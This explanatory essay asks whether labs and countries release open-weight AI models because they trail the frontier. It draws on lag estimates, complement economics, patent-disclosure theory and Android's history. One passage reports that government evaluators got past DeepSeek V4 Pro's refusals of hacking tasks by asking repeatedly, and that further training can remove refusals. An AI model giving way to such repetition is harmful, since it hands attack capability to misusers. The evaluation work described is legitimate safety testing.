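# Does support for open-weight AI depend on being behind? Chinese and American strategy and the prospects for release limits

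## Open weights, the current race, and the claim to be tested

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers pay to use it through an app or a programming interface. Meta helped popularize open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek brought new attention to them with its R1 model in early 2025, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. By December 2026, the strongest models overall were American and closed, while the strongest open-weight model was Chinese.

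Many observers explain this pattern by saying that companies and countries give models away while they are behind and would stop if they got ahead. If they are right, China and the United States might each decide whether to accept an international release limit based on where they stand in the race, or where they expect to stand in a few years. Such a limit would stop or delay publication of the weights of models above some level of capability or risk.

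### What a release hands over

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well. The resulting values hold much of what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. But the copy can be very large. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes, and running it requires data-center hardware. People without such hardware normally rent the model from a hosting company that has downloaded it. The developer may also host the model, but it has no control over the other hosts.

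Downloaded weights allow several things that a paid service does not. A hospital could run the model on patient records inside its own building, without sending data to the developer. A company can train it further on its own documents, and a researcher can study its internals. The user pays only for computing. Nobody else can alter or retire the copy, which is a real advantage for anyone building a product on it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Customers of a closed service can use only the version the provider currently runs, and only while the provider allows it.

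The same facts make a release irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, add filters, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that releases weights loses those options, because the copies sit on private machines it cannot see. Taking down the original download page doesn't remove them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection, since further training can often remove the refusals. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times. A developer that regrets being open can only withhold its next model, and the last one stays in circulation as a free rival to whatever the developer sells.

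An open-weight model is also less open than an open-source one, although politicians and companies often use the terms interchangeably. Open-source software comes with human-readable code that anyone can use to rebuild and change the program. The equivalent for AI would include the training code and a usable account of the training data, though standards groups still argue about how much detail is enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. A Swiss public consortium has released weights, data and training code together, but such disclosure is rare among the strongest models. Licenses also vary. The research group Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as free of restrictions on use and Google's Gemma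 4 as restricted. A developer can therefore release the weights of this year's model and still keep the know-how for building next year's.

Developers can imitate a closed model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They send the stronger model many prompts, collect the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. This requires only a customer's access, not the weights, so closing a model slows imitators but doesn't stop them. However, a developer who relies on distillation needs someone ahead to learn from.

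### Who leads, and by how much

On December 3, 2026, the highest-scoring publicly available model on a general index of AI ability was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, with 368. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared it with the best open-weight models. The top one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

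This method measures the lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the open model's score. When Moonshot posted Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. Twenty-nine days later it was 93, though Kimi had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so any single figure depends on when in the release cycle it is measured.

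Averaging avoids this problem but requires other choices. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the best closed model was no better. Because scores contain some error, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months. It would have been six if Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

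The choice of test matters even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in the spring of 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart that uses a single general index, puts it 2.2 months behind the closed frontier (the level of the best models at a given time), the smallest gap on the chart. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own suite of tests on the model and put it about eight months behind. AISI tested it only on hacking. On short, self-contained tasks it matched a closed model released five months earlier, but in a simulated attack on a company network it did worse than one that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

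Part of the explanation is probably that developers tune their models to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standardized tests), found open models four to six months behind where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. Another part is that models really are better at some tasks than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, ranked third in the world on one general index at its launch in July 2026, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Yet in a joint test that month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well short of the best American models at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that lets an attacker run any code, which is the most serious kind. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

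Cybersecurity is where the gap in months has the most direct use, since it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Epoch's October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March with 157, and its GPT-5.5, released in April with 162. The best closed models had meanwhile moved on to 171. (Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.)

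These figures exclude models that companies have not released. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best work, so their real lead is probably somewhat longer than the public one. The evidence for 2026 suggests that the best open-weight models were roughly two to ten months behind, and closer to ten on hacking and on questions their developers had not seen.

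### Behind whom, and in what?

China is behind at the overall frontier. In October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the top scores on Epoch's general index, all within three points of one another, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174. Computing capacity is even more lopsided. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

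Among open-weight models, China leads instead, with the United States about three months behind by Raschka's count. Chinese open-weight models are also widely used on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter handles only a fraction of all AI use, and its customers are probably more likely than most to shop around on price. Still, there is some truth in the Axios headline *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Developers are competing both to build the most capable model and to supply the model that most people build on.

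A company's position can also differ from its country's. Amazon is based in the leading country but trails Anthropic at the frontier and Moonshot in open weights. Moonshot leads in open weights and trails overall, though its Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index in October, as Franzen reported. Anyone who says that a party supports openness because it trails has to specify the race and whether the party is a company or a country.

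### Two claims in one

The position explanation combines a claim about motive, that followers favor openness *because* they are behind, with a claim about reversal, that they would close their models if they led. People tend to assert both together, but either could be true without the other. A company might open its models because it is behind, build a business around the users this attracts, and then find that closing would cost too much even after it took the lead. Or it might open them out of conviction and close them years later because the models had become dangerous.

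Companies that trail the frontier but keep their models closed are some evidence against the motive claim. In the spring of 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba offered its Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a paid service, while Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's scores put both well behind the American frontier, so trailing is not enough to make a company open. Trailing could still be why the open ones are open. Better evidence against the claim would be a developer that kept the same release policy while its distance from the frontier changed a good deal, or a leader that published its best model.

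The motive claim would also be weaker if laboratories release open weights because of something that merely accompanies being behind. A shortage of computing power is the obvious candidate. US export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, and Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that this makes open weights more attractive, because other companies can then run the model on their own machines. A laboratory short of chips is likely to be behind, but it could still take the lead through cleverer methods. If the shortage is the reason for its openness, it would have reason to stay open for as long as it lacked chips, even while leading.

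The reversal claim is harder to test because no Chinese developer has led the overall frontier. The best counterevidence would be a party that kept publishing its strongest weights after moving from behind to ahead. Without such a case, the evidence has to come from earlier software and from AI companies whose standing changed in smaller ways, and it is only as strong as the resemblance between those cases and a Chinese developer taking the lead.

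If a company stops releasing its models' weights after reaching the front, its rank may not be the reason. Models get more capable every year, so its newest model is also more dangerous and more expensive than the ones it had as a follower, and either danger or cost could explain the decision. The timing can help to separate these causes. A laboratory that withholds a model with serious hacking ability while still in third place is probably not reacting to its rank. Rank probably is the cause if a laboratory publishes its models until it reaches first place and then withholds the next one, which is only slightly stronger.

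"Close" and "lead" also need defining. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched the closed GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. This is an example of partial closing, which means withholding, delaying or restricting the strongest models while still releasing weaker or older ones. The strongest model is the best test of the reversal claim, since a leader has most reason to keep that one. Counting any open release as support for openness would make many leaders look open. A company with a three-month lead may face a free substitute by the next quarter, so it may behave much as it did before. The reversal claim is most plausible for a decisive lead, one large and lasting enough that rivals cannot soon offer a substitute.

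Finally, "China supports open weights" conflates company decisions with government decisions. Companies choose what to release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, promised the weights for November 4 and delivered them that day. Governments permit, promote or forbid releases. Xi Jinping has praised open source in speeches. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one, according to Mozilla. A company that takes the lead may stop publishing weights while its government still wants open models used around the world, and a government can ban a release that a company was eager to make. It is also much easier for a state to forbid a publication than to compel a private company to give away its best product. A release limit could therefore stop a company that wants to publish, but it would not make a new leader keep releasing its weights.

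## Why giving a model away can pay a follower more than a leader

A company that publishes the weights of an expensive model can no longer be its only seller, so it has to get its money back some other way. Software companies have faced this problem for decades, since they have often given away programs that cost a lot to write. Whether giving a model away pays depends on what else the company sells and on how much more customers would pay for its model than for the next best one. Only the second factor has much to do with whether the company is ahead or behind.

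### Profit from the product next door

Complements are products that people buy together, such as cars and gasoline. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other goes up. In *Strategy Letter V*, the programmer Joel Spolsky (2002) used this to argue that a company should want its complements to be as cheap as possible. They are cheapest when many firms sell interchangeable versions and none can charge much more than cost. A company that deliberately brings about these conditions is commoditizing its complement.

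Spolsky's clearest example is the personal computer. IBM built its PC from standard parts and published the technical details so that other firms would make memory cards and printers for it. It licensed the operating system from Microsoft, which made sure the license was not exclusive. Other manufacturers then used IBM's documentation to copy the whole computer, and Microsoft sold them all the same operating system. With so many nearly identical machines on sale, the price of a PC fell toward the cost of making one. More people bought PCs, which all needed operating systems, so much of the profit went to Microsoft even though IBM had designed the machine.

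AI models have complements too. Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs computing power, so a good free model brings more business to companies that rent out servers or make chips. A company that builds AI into its own apps also gains from cheap models, because it uses them itself. The essayist Gwern describes this pattern in *Laws of Tech*. Google, Facebook and Nvidia, which make their money from advertising or hardware, have published a remarkable number of models and data sets. Companies that sell the use of a model directly, such as OpenAI, have tended to publish less.

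Gwern also extended the idea to products with many layers. A phone, for instance, isn't much good if it lacks a radio, an operating system or apps. Customers will pay only so much for the whole product, and the technology doesn't determine how the firms divide the money. A firm that controls one layer gets a larger share if competitors crowd all the others, because then nobody else can hold out for more. Giving away a version of someone else's layer is a fairly cheap way to crowd it, and paying others to do so can be cheaper still. For example, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was an early funder of a project to replicate OpenAI's unreleased GPT-3.

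None of this requires the firm to be behind. Microsoft didn't make PCs, so it wasn't trailing anyone in that business. A cloud company that publishes models to sell more computing would still have that reason to publish them after it took the lead.

A follower that gives its model away needs something profitable to sell alongside it, and some followers have nothing of the kind. Stability AI paid to develop the Stable Diffusion image generators and then published them, which commoditized its own product. According to Gwern, it then found that few people wanted its hosting or customization services. The gains went to cheaper cloud hosts, hobbyists and specialized competitors, while companies that kept their image generators closed, such as Midjourney, did good business.

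The theory of complements is also better at explaining releases afterwards than at predicting them. Spolsky interpreted Netscape's decision to open-source its web browser as an attempt to make browsers cheap and sell more server software. But he conceded that Microsoft was already giving its browser away, and that Netscape's managers had more likely just gone along with their programmers. Sun Microsystems fit the theory even less well, because it sold hardware yet promoted Java, which lets programs run on anybody's hardware. Spolsky put this down to anger at Microsoft. If we call a release strategic when it fits the theory and a mistake when it doesn't, the theory is weak evidence of why a particular company published a particular model.

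### What a release costs

A developer gains from publishing a model if the benefits are worth more than the income it gives up. These could be sales of complementary products or services, a better reputation, improvements made by outsiders, or a weaker rival. A benefit counts only to the extent that the developer would not have gained it by selling the model.

The most a customer will pay for a model is the amount by which it beats the next best offer, taking that offer's price into account. Let *v* be what the developer's model is worth to a customer and *n* what the customer would gain from the best alternative after paying for it, both net of the cost of computing. The highest price the developer can charge is *v* − *n*. If releasing the model brings in an extra *g* per customer elsewhere, release is sure to be more profitable than charging when *g* is greater than *v* − *n*. It may be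 more profitable at a lower *g* too, since developers rarely manage to charge the full amount.

Suppose the leader's model is worth 100 dollars a year to each customer and the best free model is worth 60, so the leader can charge up to 40. A follower then finishes a model worth 85. If the follower sells it, the leader can charge 15 more than the follower and still keep its customers, so the leader can push the follower's price down to the cost of computing. Because the follower has no lead over the next best offer, it has no income to lose by publishing. Once it publishes, every customer can use the follower's model for free, and the most the leader can charge drops from 40 to 15.

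The 25 that the leader loses on each customer goes to the customers. The follower sees some of it only if they spend it on something the follower sells, or if a poorer leader is easier to catch. (A poorer leader is easier for every other follower to catch as well, so each of them would rather that somebody else did the publishing.)

Now suppose the follower overtakes the leader. Its new model is worth 110, and the old leader sells its own model, worth 100, at cost, so the new leader can charge only 10. If publishing would bring in 20 per customer from its cloud business, it should publish, even though it now leads. If its model were worth 140, it could charge 40 and would do better to keep the model closed.

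| Invented case | Value of the best model | Value of the next best offer | Highest price for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the follower publishes | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After the follower publishes | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Former follower slightly ahead | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Former follower far ahead | 140 | 100 | 40 |

A leading company benefits from closing its models only if its lead is worth more than what openness brings in. A company with a large complementary business can therefore justify staying open with a larger lead than one that depends on model sales. The same reasoning explains why leaders often publish older or weaker models. Releasing a model that is no better than the free ones already available gives up no lead, even if the developer has a much stronger model it hasn't released.

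A follower may also benefit less from releasing its models once it takes the lead. It then needs less publicity and has no leader to weaken. When outsiders improve its model, they are improving the best model in the world, and rivals can copy their work. Selling complementary products is the benefit most likely to remain, so it is the best reason to expect a leader to stay open.

### Why not just charge less?

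In the example, the follower could also have pushed the leader's price down to 15 by offering its closed model at cost. But a follower that keeps its model closed can serve only as many customers as its own machines can handle.

Suppose there are 100 customers and the follower has enough chips for ten. It can charge those ten about 20 each. To win them back, the leader would have to cut its price below 35 for everybody, which would bring in less than 3,500. It does better to ignore the follower and charge the other 90 customers 40 each, for 3,600. If the follower publishes the weights instead, any cloud company can host the model for anyone, and the leader has to come down to 15 for all 100 customers, or 1,500 in total. The release costs the leader 2,100. This is why a shortage of chips, which Kyle Chan saw as a reason for Chinese openness, makes release a stronger weapon than a price cut.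 (Hosts can run short of chips too, particularly for a model with trillions of parameters, but together they have far more than one laboratory.)

In this version, giving the model away costs the follower the 200 it was earning from its ten customers. It could earn that money because the leader preferred to keep its price high, which let the follower charge less. A follower's advantage over the next best offer is zero only if the leader is willing to compete for every customer. The chance to earn such revenue may be partly why some trailing companies, such as Alibaba with Qwen 3.6 Plus, sell their models as a paid service.

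A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't raise the price of that model later. A business that builds its product on a cheap closed model has to worry that the developer will charge more once switching is hard. Downloading the weights removes that worry, so the business may be more willing to commit to an unfamiliar supplier.

Gwern gives two examples of companies that tried to take back something they had opened. Wizards of the Coast, which owns the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, put its core rules under an open license in 2000. It expected other publishers to build on them and players to buy its rulebook, and this worked very well. In late 2022, after a big revival of the game, the company tried to bring in a new license, but it backed down when other publishers promised to fight for the old one in court. IBM had already tried something similar with the PC. After years of competition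 from copies, it introduced a new, patented internal design so that other firms would have to pay to build compatible parts, but this also failed.

Both companies wanted to close after they had benefited from openness, which gives some support to the reversal claim. They failed because the old version was still good enough for everyone else to keep using. An AI developer can close more easily because the weights it has already published fall behind the frontier within months. The promise not to raise the price is therefore worth less to an AI company's customers than it was to publishers of role-playing games.

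### Publishing to spoil a race

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice among firms competing for a patent. Only one firm can win it, and the others may then need a license to use their own research. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, pointed out that a firm that expects to lose can publish what it has. An invention must be a real advance over public knowledge to earn a patent, so publishing makes the patent harder to get. Suppose one firm is about to patent a chip that is 10% faster than any other. Its rival has a design that is only 5% faster, which is too small an advance to patent. If the rival publishes that design, the first firm's chip is only about 5% faster than public knowledge, so it can't be patented either, and the rival can go on using its own results for free. The rival can also threaten to publish unless it gets a cheap license.

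*Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) argues that publishing to spoil a leader's patent would rarely work. One reason was that American law at the time favored the first firm to invent something over the first to apply for the patent, which protected leaders from much of what laggards might publish. The United States has since moved to a rule that favors the first to apply, which Parchomovsky had noted would leave more time for spoiling. The paper's other objection still stands. A laggard close enough to spoil the patent often has a fair chance of winning it, so publishing could ruin its own chance.

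The second objection also applies to AI. A laboratory that expects to lead next year has some reason not to help make powerful models free, because customers who get used to paying nothing will be harder to charge, whereas a laboratory with little hope of leading has no such worry. If so, a laboratory's expectations matter as well as its current rank, and a follower might start withholding its weights before it takes the lead.

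Publishing can also give a follower more time. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) showed that a firm that wants a patent may still publish, because publishing raises the bar for the patent and so lengthens the race. A free AI model similarly raises the standard a paid one has to beat. In the invented example, a new closed model worth 90 could earn 30 per customer if the best free model were worth 60, but only 5 if it were worth 85. With the better free model available, rivals have less to gain from small improvements, so the follower has longer to catch up.

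A leader is less exposed in the AI race than in a patent race in one respect. A well-timed publication can destroy a patent completely, but a free model takes away only the part of the leader's income that does not depend on being better, so the leader in the example keeps its 15. Publishing also doesn't necessarily mean that a company is behind. Lichtman and colleagues found that a leader may disclose results too, because doing so makes the prize smaller and shows rivals how far behind they are, which may lead some of them to give up.

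### The record of past releases

The release rule predicts that the further a model is ahead of the free alternatives, the less likely its developer is to release it openly. The economist Mahyar Habibi tested this in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), using 86 language models from a Stanford University collection. Each had a reported or estimated score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing earns 25 points out of 100. Habibi compared each model's score with that of the best open model available when it came out, then checked whether the difference predicted which models developers released openly.

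A model that was 10 points further ahead of the best open one was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. The lead alone accounted for about 31% of the variation in release decisions. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to release a model openly than other developers with the same lead. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other for-profit companies. This fits the theory of complements, since all three have large businesses that can use a model or sell other products alongside it.

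Habibi also found that, after accounting for a model's lead, its absolute score made almost no difference to whether its developer closed it. If developers closed models mainly because of danger or cost, we would expect them to close the stronger ones regardless of the competition. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) instead gives absolute quality the main role. In its account, a weak model needs outside specialists to make it useful, so its developer opens it at least partly, gains some reputation, and leaves users to pay for hosting. A strong model can attract subscribers without that help, so its developer closes it. The two theories predict much the same thing when the strongest models are also the furthest ahead, but Habibi's data favor the lead as the explanation.

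The study's data support this explanation only weakly. The study came out in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek's R1, and none of the ten most prolific developers in the Stanford collection was a Chinese company. Few models of that period could do anything very dangerous, and MMLU does not measure danger, so the data provide little evidence of how companies behave when a model is dangerous.

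A more serious problem is that the comparison is mostly between companies. As Habibi notes, most of the top closed models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, and both have said that releasing powerful weights could be unsafe. They might have kept their models closed even without a lead, yet each of those models adds to the correlation. The release decisions for the 86 models were not independent of one another. The study also doesn't follow any one company from behind to ahead, which a test of the reversal claim would require. It shows that leading and keeping models closed went together, but not that one caused the other.

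### What outsiders add, and for whom

One benefit of giving a model away is that outsiders can improve it for free. Habibi looked for this effect in the weeks after Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023. The study compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with that of about 4,800 programmers who worked on unrelated projects. It excluded Meta's employees. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period.

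Some of that increase may have had other causes, since early 2023 was a busy time in AI and the researchers' activity was already rising slightly. Only academics clearly did more publicly visible work. The figures also don't measure how much of the new work was useful to Meta rather than to its competitors.

Habibi then built these improvements into a formal theory. A firm owns some share of all the products that could use a language model, and it has a model of quality *q* that is at least as good as the best free one. Models get better as people put computing power into using them. If the firm publishes its model, everybody's use improves it:

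next quality = *q* + *ψK*(own) + *φK*(others)

Here *K* is the computing power spent, *ψ* is the rate at which the firm's own use improves a model, and *φ* is the rate at which other people's use does. If the firm keeps its model closed, it loses the last term but can charge outsiders for access. The free rival still improves at the rate *φ* from the work of everyone who uses it. The firm compares the profits from publishing with those from staying closed, including profits in later periods. If the two are equal at some level of quality, the firm publishes below that level and stays closed above it.

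This is the same release rule, with the future taken into account. The theory also predicts that a company's willingness to publish its model first rises with its size and then falls. A small firm has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to sell access. A larger firm has more such products, and so more reason to want outsiders to help improve the model. A giant that owned most of the possible products would do most of the improving itself, so outsiders would add little and it would go back to keeping its model closed.

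The falling half of the curve comes only from solving the theory by computer, with numbers Habibi picked for illustration. The data offer some support for the rising half, since the big technology companies published more than other firms. Patents suggest that no company is near the far end. IBM had filed the most patent applications for software that generates text, but they covered only a quarter of the technical categories in which such applications appeared.

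The theory also implies that a firm with a small lead benefits from an active open-source community, because it will probably publish its model and get help in return. A firm with a large lead sells access, so it earns more if that community is weak, and Habibi points out that it might lobby for regulation to weaken it. A leader's support for release limits could therefore reflect sincere concern, commercial interest, or both, and its public statements would be the same in each case.

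### Customers who have learned one model

The argument so far assumes that customers will switch as soon as a better offer comes along, but they often don't. Spolsky admitted in 2002 that he was still avoiding the Mozilla browser, which had every feature he wanted, because he was used to a keyboard shortcut in his old one. If small habits like this can keep customers from switching, a leader might be able to publish a lot without losing them.

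In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues work out when this would happen. They imagine a developer whose customer builds an application, such as a coding assistant, on its model, and a rival developer that arrives later with its own model. The first developer chooses whether to charge a high or low fee and how open to make its model. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But the developer cannot take back what it makes public, and some of it, such as tools and technical details, also makes the rival's model easier to adapt.

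Use has another effect. The more the customer works with the first model, the better it gets at adapting that particular model, and this experience is no help with the rival's. At equal fees, the customer stays if

*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is how much the customer used the model in the first period, *k* is how much it learned from each unit of use, and *η* is how open the developer was. In other words, what the customer has learned about the old model must be worth at least as much as the help that openness gives to the new one.

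When the customer learns little about the model, keeping them would cost too much, so the developer charges the high fee, opens its model completely, and lets the customer leave when the rival arrives. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest." When learning is somewhat stronger, the customer is worth keeping, and the developer becomes much less open so that the rival's model stays hard to adapt ("Defend"). When learning is stronger still, charging the low fee is more profitable. The customer then uses the model and learns about it so much that the developer can open up again and still keep them ("Dominate"). In one of the paper's numerical examples, as learning increases, openness starts at its maximum of 1.5, drops to about 0.3, rises gradually to 0.4, and then jumps to 1.1.

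This is a problem for the simple version of the reversal claim, because a company with experienced, loyal customers might be more open than one just beginning to defend its position. In this theory, the fully open company is the one that expects to lose its customers anyway, much like a follower that has given up on winning.

The result has limits that make it harder to apply to Chinese and American openness. Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are about equally good, so their theory does not predict what a developer with a large lead in quality would do. If the customer's experience also helps with the rival's model, the third strategy can disappear. Their measure of openness also covers documentation, tools and licenses as well as weights, so a company could become more open by this measure while keeping its best weights private.

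Another difficulty is that the theory lets the first developer charge for the use of its model even when the model is completely open. This fits a company such as Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and also sells access to them on its own cloud, but only as long as customers prefer its hosting. Once the weights are public, another host can offer the same model for less, and customers can switch without losing what they have learned about using it. The developer can therefore lose revenue even if customers stay loyal to its model.

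## Software opened by followers, and what happened after it won

No AI company has yet gone from trailing to leading by a wide margin with an open model, but Google did something similar in phones with Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones. Google was behind, gave away an expensive product that it still owns, and overtook everyone else. It has never closed Android's code, but it has gained a great deal of control over the phones that run it, mostly through apps, services and contracts that the code's open license doesn't cover.

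### Why Google gave Android away

In the mid-2000s Google earned most of its money from search advertising, and most people searched on desktop computers. Google expected them to move to phones, where the operating system's developer could choose the search engine. In 2005 it bought the start-up developing Android so that people would keep using Google Search on their phones, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018).

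Google first feared Microsoft, then Apple. Most analysts had expected Microsoft to dominate phones as it had dominated PCs, according to Stratechery's *If Not for Android, Where Would Google Be?* A Google presentation, described in MacSurfer's *Eric Schmidt talks Android, search revenue in Oracle-Google IP trial*, gave the aim of Android as disrupting Microsoft and Symbian, the system on Nokia's phones. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, later testified that this put the company "under a great deal of pressure" to develop Android, Preimesberger reported in *Schmidt* (2016). By 2010 a Google executive was telling developers that Android had averted a "draconian future" of one phone and one carrier, according to Fortune (2010).

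Google trailed in phones throughout this period, which fits the claim that followers open their products because they are behind. But it opened Android to protect its large lead in search, and it never published the code for its search engine.

Google released Android under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying or publishing their changes. It chose this license to encourage wide adoption, according to the Android Open Source Project's *AOSP frequently asked questions (FAQ)*. This suited phone makers that had no software of their own to match the iPhone's. Google made its money from the apps it distributed with Android, according to *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android* by Cleary Gottlieb, Google's lawyers.

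A lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android's use of the Java programming language, said Android had generated $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit for Google since its launch, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Has Made $31bn from Android* (2016). The figures combined advertising on Android phones with sales in the Play Store, Google's app store. Oracle stood to gain from a high number, but its lawyer took the figures from Google's internal financial documents. By 2018 about 80% of the world's smart mobile devices ran Android.

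### Control without closing the code

Android's published code covers the basic functions of a phone. It doesn't include the Play Store, Google Search or Google Maps, and manufacturers have to sign a contract with Google to get those. Early versions of Android came with open-source apps for things like music and calendars, but Google gradually put its effort into closed replacements. Since 2012 it has also supplied a closed package called Google Play Services. Other companies' apps that use it for notifications, maps or location may not work properly on a phone without it. The license stayed the same, but the open code made up less and less of what people expected from an Android phone.

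The contracts gave Google further control. The European Commission objected to three sets of terms. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser. Google paid some large manufacturers and phone networks to install no other search engine. And a manufacturer that put Google's apps on any of its phones could not sell even one device running a fork (a modified version of Android) that Google had not approved. If it did, it risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones. The Commission found that this last restriction had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork.

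American antitrust officials objected to the same kind of contract. In a complaint quoted in *Google Antitrust Open* (2020), they noted that the agreements banned "fragmentation" of Android without defining it, which left Google wide latitude to decide what counted.

Google's ban on forks is older than Android's success, although these restrictions look like the behavior of a company that closed up after it won. Its program against fragmentation dated from the first version of Android, and the founding members of its alliance of phone companies had agreed in 2007 not to fragment the system, as Google (2011) pointed out when critics accused it of tightening up. In 2008 there were few Android apps, so a manufacturer that refused Google's terms lost little. A few years later customers expected the Play Store on every Android phone, which made the same condition much harder to refuse. The Commission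 counted the ban as illegal only from 2011, when by its account Google became dominant in Android app stores.

Huawei's experience gives some idea of how useful Android's open code is without Google's apps. In 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and Google stopped licensing its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's published code, and did, but its phone sales outside China fell sharply. American limits on its chip supply also hurt the company from 2020. Within China, where Google's apps had never been important, losing them mattered much less. Huawei went on to develop its own system, HarmonyOS, and by 2024 had a version without Android's code.

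### The European case

The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 and ordered it to end the restrictions within 90 days. Part of its evidence was about the effect of preinstalling an app. In 2016, Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices, which came with its search app, but under 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because people who chose a Windows phone may have already preferred Microsoft's products. Even so, it helps explain why Google would give away an operating system to get its search app onto phones.

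In 2022 the EU's General Court struck out the finding on payments that covered a manufacturer's whole range of devices, and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google lost its final appeal on July 2, 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds Google’s fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026). The Court of Justice accepted that the ban on forks was liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and so to strengthen Google's dominance.

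The Commission's remedies dealt with apps and contracts, and it never challenged the open-source model. Google now licenses Search and Chrome separately, and a manufacturer can install them on all, some or none of its devices, according to *Annex C Google OEMs agreements* from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. The next dispute is about AI assistants. On July 16, 2026, under a newer law on digital markets, the European Commission specified how Google must give competing AI services access to 11 Android features. Publishing an operating system's code evidently doesn't guarantee competitors equal access to the phones that run it.

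### Tightening after the win

Until March 2025, Google developed some parts of Android in public, such as the software for Bluetooth, and most of the rest in private. It then made all development of the operating system private. According to Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025), it did so because engineers were wasting time reconciling a public and a private copy of the code. Companies with a license for Google's apps can still see the private copy, but everyone else has to wait for a release.

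The wait for Android's source code then got longer. Heise online's *Android* reported that the code for an update that reached phones in September 2025 came two months late. From 2026 Google cut its main code releases from four a year to two, although it said it would still publish security fixes every month, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026).

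Google has also changed the rules for sideloading, which has long let Android users install apps from outside the official stores. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity with Google even if they never used its store. Frey (2025) wrote in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded internet sources than in the Play Store. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, 2026, and Google will begin extending them worldwide in January 2027.

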